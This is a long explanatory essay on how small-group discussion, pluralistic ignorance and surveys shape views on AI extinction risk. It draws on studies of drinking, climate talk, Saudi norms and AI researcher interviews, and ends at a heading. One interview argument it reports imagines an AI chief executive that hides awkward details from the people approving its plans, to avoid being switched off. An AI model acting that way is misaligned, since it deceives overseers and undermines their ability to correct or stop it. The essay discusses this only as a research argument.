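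In their second week on campus, 452 first-year students watched a seven-minute video of social scenes with alcohol and then talked for twenty minutes in groups led by an older student. In some groups, the leader described the surveys and explained pluralistic ignorance, and the students discussed how they had come to misjudge one another. In the others, they discussed how to make responsible personal decisions about alcohol. The groups averaged about 19 students, which is at the upper end of small-group size.

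Four to six months later, the researchers asked students to fill in what they described as an attitude survey for first-years, without mentioning the discussions. They had reached 143 students when the campus newspaper ran an article about the project, and they had to stop.

| At the follow-up | Discussed misjudged opinion | Discussed personal decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 66 | 77 |
| Drinks per week, women | 2.3 | 4.0 |
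| Drinks per week, men | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Drinks per week, all | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Had not drunk that semester | 21% | 19% |

Students who had discussed the misjudgement reported about two fewer drinks a week. That is a large effect for one short conversation, but the estimate is imprecise. The p-value was 0.05, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to nearly four drinks. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the researchers assigned whole residential groups to one discussion or the other but analysed the students as individuals, and people who live together tend to drink together. University officials would not accept a group with no discussion, so talking about personal decisions could also have made students drink more.

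Surprisingly, the students' own comfort with campus drinking barely changed. On a scale from 1 to 11, it was 7.0 in September and 7.1 at the follow-up. Their estimate of the average student's comfort fell from 7.8 to 7.3, but it did so in both kinds of session, so the drop cannot explain why students in one kind drank less than students in the other.

Schroeder and Prentice think that the discussion weakened the pressure to conform without changing students' idea of what was normal. They also measured how much each student feared disapproval. After the sessions on personal decisions, the most fearful students drank more than average even if they thought others were much more comfortable with drinking than they themselves were. Less fearful students who saw the same gap drank less. After the sessions on misjudged opinion, the fearful students behaved like the others. This pattern was barely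 statistically significant, but it fits the idea of an ally. A student may still think that most people enjoy heavy drinking, but find it easier to refuse a drink once she knows that some of them have doubts.

In *Climate of silence*, the psychologists Geiger and Swim (2016) studied people's willingness to talk about climate change. In a pilot survey of students at Pennsylvania State University, only 30% correctly thought that most of their fellow students were concerned about climate change.

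For their main survey, they recruited 305 students who did not doubt climate change. Each student imagined working in the library with four classmates. The group gets distracted, somebody mentions the weather, and the student thinks of saying that climate change may be affecting it, which is close to the casual opening Grace describes. The students rated how likely they would be to say it, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Those who thought most students were doubtful averaged −0.85. Those who knew most were concerned averaged −0.23, so even they were slightly inclined to keep quiet. Beliefs about the American public made no detectable difference, which suggests that the students cared about the opinions of the people who might be at the table.

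A survey like this cannot show which came first, the silence or the belief about others. Geiger and Swim therefore ran an experiment with 194 students, who came to a classroom in groups and recorded their opinions with electronic clickers. The experimenter then presented a fake graph as the class's answers, with most students appearing either concerned or unconcerned about climate change. The students expected to discuss it in small groups straight afterwards, and rated their willingness to take part.

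Concerned students were more willing to speak when the graph showed a concerned majority. Doubtful students who saw the same graph were less willing, by a similar amount, so the effect on the whole class was small and could have been due to chance. A manager who announces that most of her team is worried about AI may likewise make it easier for the worried engineers to speak and harder for everyone else. The team would then sound more united than it is, and members who had underestimated their colleagues' worry might start to overestimate it.

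Geiger and Swim also found that students who expected disagreement thought they would seem less competent, which partly explained their reluctance. Fear of being disliked did not help explain it. The researchers suggest this is because people worry about sounding ignorant on a scientific subject like climate change, and the same may well be true of AI. But the students did not expect to deal with the same group again, and colleagues who will share an office for years have more reason to care about being liked.

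The outcome in both studies was a rating on a form. The students in the experiment then held their discussions, but Geiger and Swim do not report who spoke or what they said. A larger test also gives reason for caution. Geiger, Köhler and Delabrida (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries and told some of them how many people really believe in human-caused climate change. (This is Sandra Geiger, not the Nathaniel Geiger of the Pennsylvania experiment.) The information had little effect on people's willingness to express a view in favour of climate action, with an estimated increase of 0.05 (90% interval from −0.02 to 0.11). This may be because the information described the public at large, while the students in Pennsylvania thought they were seeing the opinions of people they were about to talk to.

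### Women's employment in Saudi Arabia

In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the economists Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott measured what people did as well as what they said they would do. They brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to sessions of 30 in Riyadh. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and each knew about half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

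Half of the men, chosen at random, learned the true number. At the end, each man could either take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching app. Husbands in Saudi Arabia commonly have the final word on whether their wives work, so the choice mattered, and choosing the app meant giving up the card. Among men who had not learned the true number, 23% chose the app, compared with 32% of those who had. The whole increase came from men who had guessed too low.

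The effect had lasted when the researchers phoned three to five months later. Among the wives of men who had been told the figure, 16% had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% among the wives of men who had not been told. More wives in the first group also had jobs, but the study was too small to tell whether this was more than chance. All of these results rely on what the husbands reported.

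The team also ran an experiment with about 300 women who had shown interest in a survey company's work. The company offered each of them a one-day job, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in a shopping mall for 20% more pay. It told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to work there from 15% to 26%. So information about a whole country can sometimes change behaviour, even though it had little effect in the case of climate change. Perhaps it helped that the women got the information when they had a decision to make.

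Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men in Riyadh for their own opinion again after telling them the true number, so they could not measure persuasion directly. But the effect was the same size when they looked only at men who had supported women's employment from the start. Those men acted on a view they already held once they knew that their neighbours shared it, which is the behavioural equivalent of disclosing it. Some of the 65 men who had been opposed also seem to have responded to the number, but there were too few of them to be sure. They may have changed their minds or followed what they now knew to be the majority.

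This argument assumes the anonymous answers were honest. The researchers checked this with a list experiment in their national survey of about 1,500 men. It put support at 80%, compared with 82% when they asked directly, which is mildly reassuring.

Results also depend on which opinion researchers ask about. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, repeated questions from the earlier research and found largely the same underestimation. But the pattern was markedly different on three questions about how women's work affects the family. Similarly, the staff of an AI company might underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried but judge correctly how many would support delaying a release.

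The men in Riyadh changed their behaviour after seeing a number, without anyone having to raise the subject. But in another of the team's surveys, most Saudi men said they rarely discussed with male friends and relatives whether women should be allowed to work. Those who rarely discussed it misjudged other men's views badly, while those who discussed it often were nearly right. Grace would expect this if people find out what others think by talking. The causation could also run the other way, since the students in Pennsylvania were more willing to talk when they believed that others agreed with them. Men who already suspected that their friends supported women's employment may have found the subject easier to bring up.

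## What discussion does in like-minded groups

An engineer who shares her worry about AI only with colleagues who seem sympathetic will soon be talking in a group that already leans her way. After discussion, members of such groups tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists call this group polarization, though the members move together rather than splitting into two camps. Six engineers who start out slightly worried would typically end up more worried, while a mildly sceptical group would become more dismissive. According to *Group Polarization*, a chapter of the book *Wiser*, researchers have found this in hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries.

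### Why like-minded groups move

One explanation is that members hear more arguments for one side than the other. Suppose each of six slightly worried engineers knows two reasons to worry and one reason not to, with no overlap between them. Once they have shared everything, each knows twelve reasons to worry and six not to. The ratio is still two to one, so the discussion would make them more worried only if they also cared about the number of reasons. *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984) reports an experiment in which both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness made a difference. Real discussions can also change the ratio, because people tend to mention more arguments for the side the group favours, as Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Consensus or Diversity?* Some of the engineers' six reasons not to worry would then never come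 up.

The other explanation is that people adjust to the norm they perceive. An engineer who thinks of herself as more worried than most may find that everyone in her group is at least as worried, and raise her own estimate of the risk to remain among the most worried. According to Xia and colleagues, someone might follow a group in this way because she decides it is right, or because she wants its approval whether or not it is right. Deciding that the group is right changes her private view, but wanting its approval may change only what she says.

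The two explanations make opposite predictions about a group that contains two opposing camps. If people mainly compare themselves with others, the camps should move apart. If they respond to arguments, each camp should hear reasons it had not considered, and the two should move closer together. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the camps moved much closer together. The usual group polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison. The camps converged more on less popular topics, perhaps because people had more unfamiliar arguments to hear.

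This favours the first explanation without ruling out the second. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* maintains that arguments are enough to explain the effect. It was a reply to the psychologists Sanders and Baron, who thought that comparison with others motivates people to shift their views and that arguments make the shift easier.

People can also talk themselves into a stronger view. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often she heard the others discuss it. Members who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme, and the effect was larger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. An engineer who explains her worry about AI at lunch every week might therefore become more worried even if nobody tells her anything new.

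Discussion can move a group in a direction it did not already lean. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. The juries systematically awarded more money than their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers attributed this to arguments for a higher award being more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When people instead rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones, as group polarization predicts. AI risk might have a similar asymmetry, since a vivid account of a catastrophe is hard to answer with "that probably won't happen". If so, discussion could make even a neutral group more worried.

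But a jury can agree on an award that several members privately think is too high. To find out whether the discussion changed members' own minds, a researcher has to ask each of them separately afterward.

### The Colorado experiment

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, did ask people separately. For the experiment, which Sunstein (2009) dates to 2005, they recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They screened the participants to make sure they fitted their city's reputation, then put them into ten groups, usually of six, with everyone in a group from the same city.

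The groups discussed whether the United States should sign an international treaty to combat global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their own opinions anonymously before and after talking for about fifteen minutes.

On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Many people in Boulder had favoured the climate treaty before the discussion, and they favoured it more strongly afterwards. Many in Colorado Springs had started out neutral, and after the discussion they strongly opposed it. The two cities ended up further apart, while people within each group disagreed with one another less.

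The anonymous answers themselves became more extreme, which points to persuasion. Disclosure alone would have left them unchanged.

Two common alternative explanations also fit these results poorly. News would have had to push the two cities in opposite directions within a single session. People who give extreme answers often give milder ones when asked again, just by chance, but that would have made the groups more moderate. A wish to be consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just attacked the treaty in front of five people may not want to write down a milder opinion, even if her answer is anonymous. Because the second answers came right after the discussion, they do not show how long the change lasted.

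The sample is also effectively closer to ten observations than to 63, because members of a group influence one another. The experiment would be weak evidence on its own, but its results are consistent with a large literature.

People who were persuaded were not necessarily moving towards the truth. People in the two cities moved in opposite directions on the treaty, so if there is a right answer, those in at least one city moved away from it. Both groups may still have responded sensibly to what they heard. If they made a mistake, it was failing to allow for arguments that nobody in the room was likely to raise.

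### A public talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a similar survey about AI, but with an audience. About 180 people came to Harvard University on 11 March 2026 for an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

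Kestin presented Soares with counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing. The audience therefore heard more than one side, although the speaker with the most time to make his case was worried about AI risk.

The audience answered the same anonymous poll before and after the event. The main question was how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints of the ranges.

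The researchers could match the two sets of answers for 89 people. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one, and 54 stayed where they were. People who had known less about the subject moved more:

| Heard or read about the risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
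| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. The last row is two people out of ten, so it is very weak evidence that experts become less worried. People also became somewhat more confident in their estimates. The average rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

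Kestin and Soares take the pattern as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. It fits the idea that arguments persuade people who have not heard them yet. Most people in an audience also learn little about what the others think, so there was less of a group norm to follow than at a table of six in Boulder.

But another of their results is hard to reconcile with a lasting effect. Before the event, people who had heard a lot about the risk gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard only a little. If hearing the arguments once raises a newcomer's estimate by 12 points and the increase lasts, one might expect people who had heard them many times to arrive with higher estimates. Perhaps the effect fades, or people who read widely also find good objections. The newcomers who chose to attend may also have been unusually worried already.

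Another difficulty is that respondents answered the familiarity question only after the event. Someone who had learned a lot that evening might decide she had known only "a little" beforehand. If people who changed their minds were more likely to do this, the table would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and the rest.

The event had no control group, everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only about half the audience is in the matched sample. The poll was anonymous, but demand effects could still have influenced the answers, and the speaker also helped write up the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and possible social pressure, and note that this was one event with one speaker.

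Still, the anonymous answers moved, which is evidence of persuasion or of politeness. The poll did not measure disclosure.

### AI safety courses and retreats

Courses on AI safety use small groups like those in Colorado, but their subject matter is closer to that of the Harvard talk. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that meets weekly in small sections, each with an experienced teaching assistant. The spring 2026 curriculum covers the current trajectory of AI, evidence that AI systems can develop aims their designers did not intend, ways this could go wrong, and technical and political responses.

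Both mechanisms could operate in a group like this. The reading list determines many of the arguments newcomers encounter, and the discussions show them how worried everyone else is. Over eight weeks, members also have many chances to repeat their views aloud, which Brauer and colleagues found can make people more extreme.

Organisers could measure all this with two anonymous surveys, but no AI safety course, reading group or retreat appears to have published its participants' beliefs about the risk before and after. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) evaluated a seven-week university course in Japan, where 35 students worked in groups of five or six. At the end, 19 students answered an anonymous questionnaire, and 84% of them said they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aim for ethics and safety reasoning. The questionnaire covered learning and satisfaction but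 had no question about how likely the students thought a catastrophe was, and there was no earlier survey for comparison.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes answers from 61 people to a survey for AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on the risks of advanced AI. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. This suggests that they took the subject seriously, but doesn't show whether they already did before the course. In a comment on the analysis, someone involved in Alignment Jams, a series of AI safety events, offered to privately share participants' attitudes from before and after the first two events, so at least one organiser seems to have collected data that could show a change.

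Selection is easier to document. Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* warns that the camp, which puts people into research teams, draws people who are already interested in AI safety. Some of those who seem to enter the field because of the camp might have done so anyway. ML4Good (2026), which runs residential bootcamps of about a week, looks for applicants who are motivated to make an impact in AI safety and have already taken a first step, such as a course or extensive reading.

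A programme can look persuasive even if nobody changes their mind, because of who goes on to each stage. Suppose half the students in an introductory course are worried about AI, and worried students are twice as likely as the others to go on to a second course. Then two-thirds of the second course will be worried. If the same happens between the second course and a retreat, four-fifths of the people at the retreat will be worried.

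Not everyone arrives convinced. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* is by a participant who had learned about AI safety from books, articles and podcasts, and who applied partly to find out whether the arguments still held up among people who think seriously about them. Bootcamp participants may know the objections better than most people do, but a group of people who already accept the arguments and have chosen to spend a week on the subject is a fairly weak test of them.

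### Selection and pressure or good arguments

A sceptic can argue that agreement in AI safety groups is weak evidence about AI, because the groups attract worried people, those who stay hear mostly one side, and anyone with doubts learns to keep them quiet. Defenders can reply that most people have never thought carefully about the risk, and that newcomers become worried because the arguments are good. Students in a physics course also come to agree with one another, and few people would attribute that to group pressure.

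Selection probably explains much of how worried these groups are. The Harvard audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before Soares spoke, compared with a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The event added about six points to the initial 34-point gap. The comparison is rough, because the researchers answered more than two years earlier and the Harvard audience was told to assume that companies would face little interference. But even after a large correction for these differences, most of the gap would have existed before the talk.

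The defenders have a better case on how newcomers change their views. At Harvard, people who had heard only a little about the risk changed their views most, and the experiments with opposing camps suggest that arguments can outweigh loyalty to one's own side. But group pressure could produce some of this pattern, because people new to a subject also have less reason to trust their own judgement over a confident speaker's.

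Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. This correlation does not show whether reading about the risk makes people worried or worried people read about it. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

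A course with more applicants than places could separate selection from persuasion by admitting people by lottery. Somebody outside the programme would collect anonymous estimates of AI risk from all applicants before the course, just after it and six months later. Those who lost the lottery would be the control group, as interested in AI safety as those who won. If the two groups differed just after the course but not six months later, the new views would not have lasted.

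A third group, also chosen by lottery, could receive the readings but not meet, to separate the effect of the readings from the effect of the meetings. Field used part of this idea by randomly giving each expert one of four passages and measuring nine beliefs before and after. Three passages warned about the dangers of advanced technology. The fourth, a news article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk, served as a baseline.

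The organiser could test for group pressure by randomly placing newcomers in groups whose other members were mostly worried or mostly sceptical, and giving everyone the same texts. If newcomers' anonymous estimates moved towards those of the group they joined, the other members were influencing them. That influence might still come from arguments the members raised, so some newcomers should see only the other members' estimates, with no discussion. If their estimates moved just as far, the group's norm would explain the shift better than its arguments.

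None of this would show that the arguments were good, since a one-sided case can persuade people by leaving out the best objections. Groups could check for this by hearing those objections and then answering again. Xia and colleagues tried something similar with 16 master's students, who discussed Dutch climate policies in online groups of four. In one condition, an AI system introduced perspectives missing from the conversation, while in the other it summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Fewer students moved towards their group's extreme when they heard the missing perspectives. The sample was tiny and every group had an AI helper, so the result is only suggestive. Deliberative polls go further by giving a random sample of people a balanced briefing before they talk in mixed groups.

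## What AI researchers and the public say when asked privately

A small group can reveal hidden worry about AI only if some of its members are already worried, so it matters how worried people are in private. Researchers have asked them in questionnaires and in conversations with strangers who have no say over their careers, and the answers depend heavily on the question.

### Interviews with 97 researchers

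In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers one at a time for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates picked 92 from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences the year before, and found the other five through informal recommendations. About two-thirds worked only in universities, and 38 were PhD students. The results are now dated, because ChatGPT did not exist yet and Gates's example of an impressive system was GPT-3, an early language model.

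Gates asked about the benefits and risks of AI in general, then described AI that could do every current human job and asked whether and when it would arrive. Two arguments followed:

- Highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous. Gates imagined telling an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, when nobody knows how to express such an instruction fully in mathematics.
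- Such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. The AI chief executive notices that its plans fail whenever people intervene, so it leaves the awkward details out of the memo that they have to approve.

Gates and Maheen Shermohammed analysed the transcripts together and counted people as accepting an argument if they ever called it valid. By that rule, 55 of the 95 people who responded to the first argument (the alignment problem) accepted it, or 58%, and 55 of 91 accepted the second, or 60%. However, 58 of the same 95 people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. If everyone who ever called it invalid were counted as rejecting it, 61% would have rejected it.

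Some of the doubters expected researchers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or testers to catch it before release. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen people said they were more concerned about people misusing AI.

Probably few of those who agreed were disclosing a worry they had kept private. Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and 30 of the 55 who accepted the argument had not. They might have had the same worry without knowing the term. But in a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), a post containing 11 of the interviews, Gates says that most people from the conference sample had not thought much about AI's longer-term future. Some interviewees seem to have formed their opinions as they talked. Thirty said at some point that AI of this kind would never arrive, yet nine of them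 also estimated when it would. The analysts checked four of the nine and found that the estimate came later in the conversation.

Gates also asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. The share among all 97 was probably lower, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed unmoved or annoyed.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, which is a high figure for one conversation with a stranger. Twelve (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. The question about beliefs did not cover which way they had moved. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Some people may have come away with a clearer idea of why they were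 not worried.

The replies about work are also puzzling. During the interviews, 13 people expressed some interest in doing alignment research, but none of them later reported doing anything new. The 12 people who did report something new had all either said they were not interested or given no answer. These numbers are small, and nearly all of the interested people had said they would first need to learn more or find a specific problem to work on. But some of them may have expressed interest only to be polite.

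Gates compares the interviews to therapy, because the relationship between the two people affects how open the interviewee is, whatever the quality of the arguments. Gates thinks it helped to be friendly, to know the field and to have a position at Stanford. These qualities are good for having a real conversation but less good for measuring private views, because they make demand effects more likely. Gates was also paying the interviewees. But they faced no obvious penalty for disagreeing, and about 40% never accepted the alignment argument.

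The recruiting email did not mention AI safety, so it should not have attracted people already interested in the subject. But few people answered it, and Gates says in another comment that this biased the sample towards friendly people. There was no questionnaire before the interviews and no comparison group, so even the reports of changed minds depend on people's memory of what they used to think.

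### An open question to thousands

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a much larger group, conducted without an interviewer. The team, at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to a public archive. The survey ran in June and July 2024. About 7.6% of those invited started it, 5.3% finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Over three-quarters of these came from people in universities or research organisations.

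The team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 responses by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per response. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which the team defined as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, was 3.4%, or about 126 people.

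The 3.4% figure depends on how the team divided answers into categories. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One of the answers under safety was that AGI is approaching and we are not ready. All five categories add up to 12%, so the share whose main worry was powerful AI getting out of hand is between 3.4% and 12%. It is probably below 12%, because one answer could count in several categories and some answers were mild. At 12%, this worry would be about as common as worry about malicious use.

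Karanam, the team's main coder, similarly says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Karanam still concludes that these fears are a small part of researchers' concerns.

But respondents could name only one worry. An engineer who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone might still write "deepfakes" because she saw one last week and is certain there will be more. She would correctly be counted among the people whose main worry isn't extinction, but it would be wrong to conclude that she thinks extinction is unlikely.

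### Asking for a probability

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its surveys include the question about extinction or severe disempowerment that Kestin and Soares later adapted for their Harvard audience. The 1,321 people who answered it in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The latest results are from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers. The median doubled from 5%, while the mean hardly moved. If people mostly answer in round numbers, a small shift near the middle can move the median from 5% to 10%.

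O'Donovan and colleagues think that the AI Impacts approach undermines the value of its findings. They have three main objections:

- It treats researchers as if they had special access to the future.
- A single number hides how uncertain they are and how much their reasons differ.
- Someone who thinks about the risks of AI in other terms has no way to say so.

They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Grace, who has led the survey four times, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust and credible the survey's methods are.

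The UCL team has a point about the numbers. Many researchers have probably never tried to work out a probability of extinction, and someone who has no idea may write 5% because zero would sound arrogant. Answers also vary with wording. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question. But these are better reasons to doubt 10% as a forecast than to doubt it as a sign of concern, because a researcher who thought the whole idea was absurd could have answered 0%.

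The UCL and AI Impacts results contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Both surveys polled people who publish AI research, in the second half of 2024 or just before it. The typical researcher could well give extinction a 10% chance while only a few percent of researchers name it as their greatest worry.

### Lists of risks and opinion polls

A third method is to have people rate each danger on a list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with 272 experts over three rounds of questions in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, assuming business as usual.

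These numbers are hard to take at face value. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The actual figure would be lower because the risks overlap, and the definition of catastrophe was broad enough to include a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Even so, people who consider 24 dangers one at a time may give each a substantial probability without checking what those probabilities imply together.

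In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. People can tick "somewhat likely" in a second without committing to anything, so it is hard to know how much fear is behind the answer.

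| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 AI researchers, mid-2024 | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts | 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, late 2025 | Probability of catastrophe from each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 risks |
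| YouGov for Yahoo News | 1,770 US adults, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |

People may also share a view in conversation simply because someone asks. Suppose an engineer asks five colleagues at lunch whether they think AI could kill everyone. If they are typical of the people AI Impacts surveyed, several will say something like "maybe 10%". They would be disclosing a view they already held, but they probably hadn't mentioned it because nobody had asked and they had been thinking about other things. The engineer may be shocked and conclude that they had all been hiding it, when they may not even be very afraid.

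### Who answers these surveys

Most of the researchers who received these surveys did not respond. About a tenth of those AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did, and even fewer responded to the UCL team. If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the results would overstate how worried researchers are.

In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, roughly estimated how much self-selection could have skewed the 2023 AI Impacts survey. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as unworried ones, the true share would be only about 20%. The three-to-one ratio is an assumption, but it shows how far off the results could be. Worried researchers might instead be less likely to answer, if they are tired of the question. The UCL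 team expects some self-selection in its own sample.

The two large surveys are also dated, since both are from 2024, before two years of rapid progress and several widely reported incidents with AI agents. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests considerable unease, but people could want to slow down because they worry about jobs or misuse, without expecting extinction.

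### Are insiders hiding more?

None of these surveys compares people's private answers with what the same people say openly. The most direct claim that the two differ comes from Jacob Coxon, who worked at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears the same people express fear.

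Coxon was in a position to know, but he is one person describing conversations that nobody else can check. He was also worried enough to resign in protest, so he may have heard more fear from his colleagues than a randomly chosen employee would.

Some insiders talk publicly about the risk of extinction from AI. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. That is at least as high as the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, which set no ten-year limit. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom talk openly about extinction. Palisade found them through its own contacts and, according to Smartmania, acknowledges that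 they are not representative. Their willingness to speak is weak evidence about colleagues who declined or were never invited.

The UCL survey is a weak test of Coxon's claim. Karanam reports that about the same share of respondents named existential risk in universities and in industry. If people in companies were much more frightened in private, one might expect a difference. But industry includes many firms far from the frontier of AI, so the survey could easily miss a few hundred frightened people at two or three laboratories.

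### What people think others think

People can misjudge how common a concern is even when it isn't secret. In a 2022 survey of 6,119 Americans, the psychologists Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber found that 66% to 80% supported each of several major climate policies, but respondents guessed on average that only 37% to 43% of Americans did. Supporters thought they were in the minority, even though most people were free to say they supported the policies and polls on the subject were easy to find.

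Part of a gap like this can come from ignorance. People who don't know how many others hold an opinion tend to guess near the middle, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. This cannot fully explain the gap on climate policy, where the average guess was below 50%. But it could produce a gap on AI, because if 3.4% of researchers are most worried about extinction, nearly any careless guess will be too high.

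No published study appears to have asked people how worried they think others are about AI risk and compared their guesses with actual levels of worry. Pluralistic ignorance about AI risk is therefore an assumption, though it may well be correct, given how often researchers find the pattern elsewhere.

In interviews with AI researchers, Gates asked some of them what they would like to change about their colleagues' attitudes to AI. Of the 41 who answered, 18 said their colleagues should care more about ethics or safety. This may be because many researchers privately care but each thinks the others don't, or because their colleagues really don't care.

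People may also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how preoccupied researchers are with extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate public debate about AI and draw attention to extreme promises and threats, which could create this impression. Such an overestimate would be Miller's large-group version of pluralistic ignorance. Coxon says that senior people inside an AI company sound calmer than they feel, so researchers there might underestimate their colleagues' fear even if outsiders overestimate it.

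Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking the staff of several AI companies for their own probability of extinction and for a guess at their colleagues' median answer, and paying for accurate guesses as the economists did in Riyadh. Both questions would have to use the same wording. If the researchers asked for a guess about "worry" and compared it with answers about probability, they could find a large misperception even if the staff had judged their colleagues correctly. An engineer who has read about the UCL survey might guess that hardly anyone in her field is worried, while one who has read about the AI Impacts survey might guess that most people are.

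## Forecasters and experts who argued about AI risk in teams

People who answer surveys about AI risk seldom have to defend their estimates to someone who disagrees. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, has twice paid people who disagreed about AI risk to debate it together for weeks or months. Neither side persuaded the other much in either project.

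### The persuasion tournament

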